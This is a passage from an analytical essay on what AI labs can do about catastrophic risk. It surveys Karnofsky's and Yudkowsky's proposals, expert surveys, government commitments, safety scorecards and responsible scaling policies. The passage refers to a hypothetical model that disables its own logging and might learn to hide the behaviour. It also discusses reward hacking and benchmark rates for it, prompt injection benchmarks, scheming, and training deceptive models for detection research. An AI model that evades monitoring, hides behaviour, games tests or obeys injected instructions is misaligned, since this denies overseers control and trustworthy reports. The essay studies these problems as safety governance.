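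He begins with the danger that a company builds a very powerful system that it cannot control, or that a less careful group steals one. He gives this as a reason for alignment research, stronger security than customers would pay for, and safety standards. He uses "safety standards" to mean statements, made in advance, of which capabilities would make a system dangerous and what the company will do if a system has them.

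Karnofsky also advised labs to avoid hype. His best guess was that the fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers a lab released, the better, because excitement attracts money and careless competitors before anyone is ready. One of his reasons was that transformative AI, which would dramatically speed up science and technology, had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

Much of the advice is about preparing for a time when safety and profit conflict. A company can choose a legal form that gives its directors more freedom to put the public first. It can warn its staff and investors that it may one day refuse to sell a very profitable model. It can also decide in advance whom to notify if it finds it has built something dangerous. Karnofsky thought commitments about such situations should generally not be binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail.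 This is at odds with the earlier proposals for cooperation, since a promise to share the winnings of a race works only if the winner cannot get out of it.

Unlike Stein-Perlman, Karnofsky listed measures he would not prioritise, namely restricting content such as pornography, making models as widely available as possible, and urging governments to pay more attention to AI. When a company presented a decision as good for humanity, he often asked himself whether the wish to sell a product could justify it equally well. His emphasis on government has since changed. In the 2025 interview, he said he saw no way to reach low risk without an important role for government policy.

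He wrote that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions. That is good evidence that labs can do these things, but it also means his advice contains few of the unfamiliar actions Stein-Perlman hoped to find.

### Nearcasting

A goal-first list depends on assumptions about the future, and Karnofsky knew that an action could help in one future and do harm in another. In 2022 he proposed reducing this problem through nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. He thought this worthwhile partly because people will have the least time to work out a response if powerful AI arrives soon.

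His example is an imaginary company called Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety reasons without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one. These assumptions make it possible to discuss what Magma should do with that time.

Stein-Perlman recommends nearcasting too. One of his questions is which facts about the world make an action possible, something his list of affordances doesn't cover. An action might require a lab to have a particular AI capability, for example, or require every major lab to believe in the danger.

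Advice from a nearcast depends on its assumptions, and the delay assumed for Magma looks optimistic now that rivals can release flagship models within days of each other.

### The objection that labs should stop

A commenter objected that Karnofsky had left out the best action. They argued that if AI could kill everyone, companies should shut down their AI research, perhaps for a few centuries. They did not expect regulation or gentle persuasion to achieve this, but thought intense moral stigma might, as it had held back other fields of research.

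Someone, apparently Karnofsky, replied that a reliable way to slow AI down worldwide would be worth considering, but that advising particular companies to shut down was not a promising step towards it. In this view, partial progress would be worse than none if it slowed only the more cautious companies.

The 2013 race model supports the commenter in the earlier example of three labs with capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The risk of disaster is 80% with all three labs in the race, but falls to 50% if the leader shuts down, because the second lab is then ahead by 0.5.

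However, the model assumes that all the labs fear a disaster equally. Suppose the second lab doesn't believe in the danger and takes no precautions. If the leader stays in the race, it can win with a safety level of just under 0.2, so the risk is still about 80%. If the leader shuts down, the second lab wins and a disaster is certain.

Karnofsky thinks the real world is more like the second case. He told 80,000 Hours that too many people in AI do not believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, these people would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He accepted that AI progress would slow a little. He benefits financially from Anthropic's success, which is a reason for caution about his argument. The argument is also hard to check because it depends on how rivals would react to something that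 has not happened.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* bases its criteria on a more pessimistic scenario. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and it came out in May 2022. He expected that, for at least a year, the first project to build AGI would be unable to use its system safely to prevent others from destroying the world, while anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world immediately.

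He therefore described what a project needs to get through that year. Each of the six dimensions has several grades, and these are the lowest grade and the one he considered good enough.

| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with power over the project opposes the very idea of aligning AI | The whole board understands the danger, and accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the disks if the board tries to release the system |
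| Research closure | Staff can get away with not publishing, at some personal cost | All staff agree with secrecy and see only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders have an explicit long-term commitment to humanity's values, and make it their first priority not to destroy humanity themselves |
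| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI does not automatically do what they want | Someone able to invent deep new alignment measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract donors and researchers | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

These standards weaken the case for mergers. Yudkowsky argued that when a project with adequate secrecy merges with one that has looser secrecy, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation, which is inadequate. He thought much the same was true of the other dimensions. A merger could give two labs a longer lead but lose the security that one of them had.

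A lab can act on some of these standards directly, by vetting its staff and keeping its most dangerous system on computers with no outside connection. These would be sensible precautions even if Yudkowsky's scenario were wrong in its details. But a lab can't simply decide to be two years ahead, and in late 2026 no frontier lab appears to be.

The alignment mindset is harder still. Yudkowsky thought that people who lack it cannot easily tell who has it, and he had no clear instructions for acquiring it. In 2017 he wrote that a project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, with Paul Christiano as a possible alternative. So this standard does little to help a lab that doubts Yudkowsky's judgement.

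### Levers sorted by who has to take part

Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review, has a more neutral purpose. It sorts the levers available to AI developers into roughly three groups.

- **Inside the lab.** A lab can test its models for dangers, set up an internal audit team or ethics board, improve its security, offer a model only through a controlled online service, and give its board the authority to pause research.
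- **Outside the lab, but alone.** It can write licences that forbid certain uses, make voluntary safety commitments, or state its concerns publicly, so that others with the same concerns realise that they are not alone.
- **Together with other labs.** Labs can share reports of incidents, try to break each other's models, lend each other engineers, keep account of each other's computing power, or pause together when tests find a dangerous ability.

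Maas lists the actions a lab can take separately from the ways other people could influence its decisions, including regulation, industry standards and pressure from employees.

The grouping also roughly indicates how soon a lab could act. A lab can start on the first two groups by itself, but the third requires willing partners and perhaps legal advice on competition law. The boundaries are not exact. Maas puts the Windfall Clause and the promise to stop and assist in the third group, although a single lab can make either promise, and OpenAI made the promise to stop and assist alone.

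Maas does not endorse everything in the review, and he estimated that it covered at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions.

### One dangerous model, four answers

The differences between these methods are easier to see if we ask what the lab should do with a particular model, such as the one in the earlier example that switched off the logging and needs three months of repairs.

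AI Impacts' list would give the lab many options. The lab could try to align the model, do research that makes alignment cheaper, invite an auditor in, change what its rivals believe about the danger, or agree with them to avoid such systems. The list also includes deploying the model as it is. The lab might find an option it had not considered, such as showing its rivals what happened, but the list would not help it choose.

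Karnofsky's advice is more definite. The lab should already have identified interference with monitoring as a sign that a model is dangerous, and written down what it would do if it found such a model. Its investors should have known that a delay like this might come. In the meantime, the lab should guard the model closely, seek help from outside safety researchers, and avoid showing off what the model can do. If a lab had made none of these preparations, much of this advice would be more useful for its next model.

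By Yudkowsky's standards, a lab is unfit to handle such a model if the board could overrule the engineers and release it, if nobody understands the behaviour well enough to fix its cause and three months of work would only teach the model to hide the behaviour, or if the lab is not far enough ahead to take longer when it has to. That may well be true, but it leaves open what an unfit lab should do now.

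The lab can use Maas's levers to order its options by how long they take. Today, it can run more tests and ask its board to delay the release. It can then draft a licence that forbids customers from using the model in sensitive systems. It will take longest to ask other labs to look for the same behaviour in their models and propose that they all pause if they find it.

All four lists include security. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors drew on many of the same ideas and some were reading each other's work. None of them tested whether labs that followed their advice became safer.

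The lists differ most over publicity. Stein-Perlman's essay includes demonstrating AI risk as a way to change what other labs believe, and Maas lists sharing safety-relevant information. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky worry more about what else people might learn. A video of a model finding and disabling logging software would warn people about misaligned AI, but it would also show them how capable the model is. Karnofsky feared that many people who saw such things would conclude that AI is powerful and frightening, so people like themselves had better build it first.

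### Later lists

Several lists from 2024 and 2025 give more detail on when an action is appropriate. In 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist of goals for his company or a similar one. He presented it as his own opinion, not a commitment by Anthropic.

Bowman arranged his goals by how capable the best models are. Before AI can do every job that people can do remotely, a lab should learn how to get useful research out of its models without disaster, and build safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause it. In the next period, models do much of the safety research. He thinks a lab is unlikely to recover from a major error once models are far more capable than people, so it must have solved the biggest safety problems by then.

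Bowman also gave labs a way to check their safety policies, which he called the LeCun Test after the AI scientist Yann LeCun. If another lab adopts a copy of a well-written policy and entrusts it to someone who thinks the danger is mostly nonsense, that lab should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everybody can see.

In the first period, Bowman's top priority is perhaps to stay close to the frontier, as far as safety allows, because much of the research needs advanced models. Stein-Perlman's list includes the same action, "pursue AI capabilities", as one that could help or harm. Bowman's argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that sells advanced models. One reader objected that Bowman left some of the hardest questions to outside institutions without asking whether they could handle them.

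Karnofsky listed 39 projects in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He recalled that in earlier years he had been unable to tell readers what to do about AI and had ended a series of essays with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action. By 2025 there was plenty of work with measurable results. For example, researchers can deliberately train a deceptive model and then test methods of detecting the deception.

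Another of Karnofsky's examples is reward hacking, in which a model passes the test for a task without doing what the user wanted, such as by writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of calculating them. Developers can tell the model during training that this is acceptable, and tell it the opposite when people start using it. This is meant to keep training from reinforcing a habit of ignoring instructions. He says it apparently works to some extent.

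Karnofsky was especially interested in measures cheap enough for other companies to copy. He compared them to solar power, which early research spending eventually helped make competitive with coal on price. In terms of the alignment tax, a lab that finds such a measure lowers *T* for its rivals as well as for itself. Karnofsky listed the 39 projects he happened to know about and did not claim they were the best ones.

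The interviewer also asked when Anthropic would halt development. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to, rather than at any particular level of ability. If the model's intentions were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would lead governments or other companies to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on. The model that switched off the logging would probably be one of these unclear cases, unless the engineers found out why it had done so.

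*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four scenarios that differ in how much willingness there is to act. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, there is very little support within the company, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power.

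Under Plan C, a lab could spend three months on the repair if its lead was at least that long. Under Plan D, the safety team might have no power to delay the release. It would have to look for a partial fix that its managers would accept, perhaps a second copy of the logs on a computer that the model cannot reach.

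## From lists to surveys, official menus and scorecards, 2023 to 2026

Stein-Perlman, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky each gave his own view of what labs could or should do. In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, surveyed several dozen experts on a long list of possible measures. Governments soon drew up their own lists, and outside groups began grading companies on what they had done.

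### Fifty statements

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed specialists from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations on 50 statements about what "AGI labs should" do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, including 25 who worked at a lab. The researchers took the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, from published proposals, and from conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and took a median of 11 minutes to finish the survey.

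They agreed with nearly everything. The mean rating was 1.39, and on average only 4.6% of people disagreed with a statement. Fifty of the 51 respondents, or 98%, supported each of these five practices:

- assessing a powerful model's risks before deploying it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to manipulate people
- commissioning outsiders to audit it
- restricting who can use it and how
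- hiring external "red teams", who attack a model to find its weaknesses

Monitoring how people use deployed models had the same level of support, as did checking research for possible harms before publishing it.

Support was weakest for giving others advance notice, letting rivals look at a model, and holding back a model because it was too far ahead.

| Labs should... | Mean rating | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
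| notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 0.44 | 42% |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing one | 0.64 | 57% |
| let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment | 0.72 | 59% |
| notify the people a model will harm before deploying it | 0.89 | 56% |
| notify a government before deployment | 0.90 | 73% |

Only 13% of the experts disagreed with notifying other labs, while 45% chose "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know". Still, the experts were least ready to endorse actions that required rival labs to deal with each other, which the proposals of 2013 to 2020 had depended on.

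Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff were the most favourable group, with a mean of 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The gap between labs and academia is doubtful, because averaging the paper's own means for each statement gives about 1.42 for lab staff and 1.45 for academics. It is unclear why the two calculations differ so much.

Lab staff were less keen than other respondents on some of the measures that would restrict them most. They rated pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities at 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They rated notifying a government before deployment at 0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics. None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant, with about a dozen people in each of the other groups.

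Respondents also suggested 50 more practices. Two separately proposed merge-and-assist clauses, which resemble OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise. Another wanted labs to tell each other how much computing power they have and what they plan to train, so that no lab misjudges a rival as the US Air Force misjudged Soviet missiles. Other suggestions included protecting whistleblowers, publicly predicting how often AI will cause harm, keeping the option to abandon AGI and build narrower products, and limiting harm to AI systems in case they are sentient.

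### How much the agreement proves

In the GovAI survey, 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Two of them could still disagree about whether the hypothetical model that switched off the logging was sufficiently dangerous or just had a bug to fix after release. The statement also does not mention the $2 billion that the pause would cost, or the rivals that would carry on.

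Schuett and colleagues kept the statements abstract on purpose, and suspect that this raised agreement. They did not ask respondents for their reasons. They also did not specify when labs should act, so some respondents may have had the next year in mind and others the period just before AGI. They still consider broad agreement a useful foundation, because others can work out the details later.

The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the survey in 2025. Both reviewers rated it highly but raised similar doubts. One asked whether most of the sample already shared the priorities of AGI safety, and thought the answers captured agreement in principle without the trade-offs that real decisions involve. The other pointed out that approval is not very surprising when researchers take statements from labs' own practices and then ask lab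 staff about them.

The list of respondents who agreed to be named supports the concern about the sample. It includes Karnofsky; Carl Shulman, who helped write the 2013 race model; and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between labs. Some of the people who had proposed actions for labs were now judging a list of such actions. The survey is good evidence of what this circle of experts would support, which may help get a practice adopted. It cannot show whether audits prevent accidents, and in May 2023 OpenAI's third-party audits were still only an announced plan.

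Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked more directly about results in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They also asked the experts for their reasons. Only about 8% of these experts worked in industry, whereas about half of the GovAI respondents worked at a lab.

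The favourites were similar, but support was lower and depended on the risk.

| Measure | Experts who thought it would be effective, by risk area |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Danger limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

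At least 91% of the experts considered every measure technically feasible.

These ratings are still opinions, and they are based on the assumption that the law requires each measure, companies carry it out well, and competent regulators oversee it. A lab that adopts the same measure on its own, in a hurry and without oversight, may get much less benefit from it. Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

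### Governments write their own menus

In Schuett and colleagues' simple model of what might follow their survey, companies try out different practices, the best ones become accepted, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. They expected these steps to overlap, and governments acted without waiting for the middle two.

In July 2023, less than three months after the survey closed, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders help test their models, to protect unreleased model weights, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

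That October, shortly before hosting the first international AI safety summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It describes nine kinds of practice, including frontier safety policies, and offers them as a voluntary menu for the few companies at the frontier.

The European Union also passed a law, the AI Act of 2024, which places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties, and companies that don't sign it can show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

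Outside testing appears in all of these texts, so it is possible to follow how the wording changed.

| Date | Text | What a lab does about outside testing | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GovAI survey | "Should" commission third-party audits before deployment | Expert opinion |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Commits to internal and external red-teaming | Voluntary promise |
| October 2023 | British menu | Is encouraged to let independent evaluators test models, especially before deployment | Government advice |
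| 2024 | EU AI Act | Must evaluate its model, try to break it, and document the results | Law |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Will have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Voluntary way to comply with the law |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk | Law |

The wording grew stricter unevenly as advice became law. The European code has the strictest wording on outside evaluators, but companies choose whether to sign it. Even a signatory may go without them if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The AI Act's article on evaluation does not specify who must do the testing. A lab that makes little use of outside evaluators could perhaps satisfy SB 53 by disclosing that fact.

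The code still puts more pressure on a lab than the White House promise did. A company that signs the code and then skips the outside test loses its easiest way to show European regulators that it obeys the act, whereas a company that broke the White House promise mainly risked embarrassment.

The same practices appear on list after list, which can make the evidence for them look stronger than it is. Uuk and colleagues, for example, cite the GovAI survey, the White House commitments and the British menu as sources for third-party audits, then ask a new group of experts about such audits. Each text gives the idea some authority, but none includes a test of whether audits reduce harm.

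### Turning a list into a percentage

Unlike a list, a scorecard requires deciding how much each action is worth and what evidence shows that a lab has taken it. Stein-Perlman left his 2023 list unranked, but he later made these decisions for his website, AI Lab Watch (2025), which scores seven companies in seven categories. He used public information to score the companies on narrower criteria within each category. He weighted both the criteria and the categories by their importance for safety and by how much the available information reveals.

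In July 2025, Anthropic came first and Google DeepMind second. Multiplying each score by its weight gives the points that make up the total.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points | DeepMind's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 | 29% | 7.8 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 0.6 | 8% | 1.7 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 | 56% | 7.8 |
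| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 | 4% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 | 13% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 | 26% | 1.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 27 | | 21 |

"Scheming" means that a model pretends to be aligned while undermining safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting a model from the most capable spies in the world.

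More than three-quarters of Anthropic's points come from risk assessment and safety research. It scored 3% on scheming, so reaching 50% there would have raised its total by about ten points.

The result depends less on the exact weights than one might expect. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26% and DeepMind 20%. The order changes only if the weights reflect a different view of the danger. For example, if a reader counts only scheming, extreme security and planning, and keeps their relative weights, DeepMind leads with a dismal 10% or so to Anthropic's 5%.

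In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When he launched the scorecard, one reader asked roughly what a score like 27% meant, and another asked why the site had so many numbers if he had doubts about them. He replied that they were still much better than nothing. The website describes its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Nobody has shown that a lab at 40% is half as dangerous as one at 20%, so the percentages are best read as a guide to where labs differ. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site that September.

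### Turning a list into a letter grade

The other main scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's index, which is graded by a panel of outside experts. For the latest edition, from July 2026, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Seven experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise, and could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

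Its published letters for Anthropic convert to numbers as follows.

| Domain | Grade | Value of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The letter grades average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The institute presumably averages the exact domain marks and rounds each one down to a letter for display. Rounding down would also explain why 2.66 is a C+, since a B− starts at 2.7.

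OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The index lists this grade as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text. If five reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have raised the score to 2.3 by each raising one domain grade by a single step, for example from C to C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

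Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. The current harms domain has nine indicators, while governance and accountability has four, three of them about whistleblowing. The GovAI survey did not ask about whistleblowing, which entered the list only as one respondent's suggestion. A lab's treatment of whistleblowers can now have a large effect on a sixth of its grade if the reviewers choose to emphasise it.

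The index and the surveys also involve some of the same people. Stuart Russell and Robert Trager answered the GovAI survey and now sit on the index's panel. Uuk and two of his co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute. The grades are therefore not an independent check on what the surveyed experts believe, though this overlap does not make them wrong.

### Scoring the promises

A scorecard can also measure companies against their own commitments. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed marking scheme and applied it to the public record of all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%.

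That summer, Stein-Perlman's scorecard gave OpenAI 17%. This is compatible with the higher figure in the White House study, because that study measures how far a company has visibly kept a fairly modest set of promises, whereas Stein-Perlman measured companies against what he thought would prevent a catastrophe.

### When a lab says nothing

All of these scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. This is a particular problem for security, where a careful lab may have good reasons not to publish details.

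The three scorecards treated this silence differently. Wang and her co-authors gave 11 of the 16 companies zero for protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. Stein-Perlman made extreme security 12% of the total score, and no company scored above 5% on it. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it, and instead looked at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. A lab with excellent but secret security would therefore score badly on security in the first two scorecards and get no credit for it in the third.

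Counting nondisclosure as failure gives labs a reason to disclose more, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish secrecy from negligence. Leaving the subject out of the scorecard avoids that problem but omits one of the most important safeguards from the grade. The institute acknowledges this difficulty and says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful because it cannot verify them.

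Its reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Staff might not complain because they are content, or because they are afraid to speak.

Companies may get too much credit even for detailed publications. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in a post that companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims. A scorecard that only checked whether such reports existed would not reflect this.

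Changes to an index can also make its scores hard to compare over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their main models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers say companies do disclose less about training data and computing power. But the 2025 edition also added indicators and companies, including xAI, which scored only 14, so part of the fall could come from these additions. IBM had the highest score, 95, but is not one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index.

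### Writing for the grader

A lab that knows the criteria can improve its grade without becoming much safer. The institute's website explains how each company could raise its future score "with relatively modest effort". The institute intends to influence companies this way, by creating reputational pressure for higher standards. Some of its advice would be hard to follow without changing how a company works. OpenAI, for example, would have to take away its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A company could more easily follow other advice, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, without changing its behaviour.

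Reviewers can sometimes tell when a company's conduct differs from its policy. They found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The institute credits investigative journalists with uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed, so reviewers may have little evidence besides the policy when no journalist has investigated.

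Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also got slightly higher grades for safety frameworks because they had signed general safety commitments, though neither has published a framework. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

Two of the Future of Life Institute's indicators for information sharing concern the institute itself. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists that statement among the institute's own projects. A lab could publish everything it knows about its models and still miss this indicator because it opposes a ban. The effect on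 the grade may be small, since reviewers choose their own weights, but the grades would be easier to interpret if openness were scored separately from agreement with the institute's policy positions.

### Testing the models instead

Another way to avoid rewarding labs for their documents is to score what their models do. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks, launched by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan. One benchmark measures how often models reward-hack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

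Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result. Attackers got it to follow their instructions within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. A single grade for Google would hide the differences between its models and between their results on the two tests.

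Labs cannot improve these results as easily by rewriting a policy, although they could still train a model to do well on a known benchmark. The results also cover only part of what the surveys and menus recommend, because testing a released model cannot show whether the company's board could have stopped the launch, how well the company guards the weights, or what it does with more capable models it has not released. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks developed with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it scores.

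## Conditions on training and release, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how the model learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model and its training data because it feared malicious uses, and released a much smaller version instead. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives fake news stories as an example of such uses.

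The small version had 124 million parameters, or weights, compared with 1.5 billion in the full one. In May, OpenAI adopted a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time. By August it had published a version with 774 million parameters. OpenAI expected to publish the full model within a few months, but warned that misuse of that version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change the plan. The plan did not change, and OpenAI released the full model in November with its code and weights.

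According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI reported in November that people found GPT-2's text convincing but that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so holding GPT-2 back no longer achieved much. OpenAI still completed the staged release to give the developers of future models a test case.

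A lab acting alone could gain only as much time as its rivals allowed, in this case less than nine months. OpenAI also decided what to do with GPT-2 only after building it, and never published a test that the model had to pass before the next stage.

### From a danger to a decision

A frontier safety policy sets out conditions on training and release in advance. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024. An example of such a condition is the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026.

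1. The lab names a danger. Here it is AI that takes over AI research, which could bring on every other danger very quickly.
2. It sets a threshold. Anthropic will treat this one as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.
3. It tests for the ability. For the doubling, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models.
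4. It attaches safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. At least one outside expert must also review its account of the risks.
5. It says who decides. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

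Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate therefore brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Suppose chips run short, so that progress without AI's help would fall to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. The AI has doubled the speed of progress, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row. But Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, because it clarified in July that overall progress has to accelerate. It reasons that a steady trend may well continue. A lab in that position would already depend heavily on AI systems for research, though, so it might want the logs and the outside review anyway.

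Anthropic had also clarified the definition in April, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining that year's rewrite of the policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in testing models for biological dangers. The company's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that passes might still be little help to someone making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were also ambiguous. Stronger models become available before such trials finish.

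OpenAI has proposed that labs base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Labs can calculate perplexity quickly and cheaply, without waiting for a trial. But like computing power, it measures general ability and does not show what dangerous things a model can do. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

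Labs also check their own compliance. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter set for more dangerous models. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that these safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before the broader standard would have applied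 to the company.

### The promise to stop

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

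Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made a similar promise in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds.

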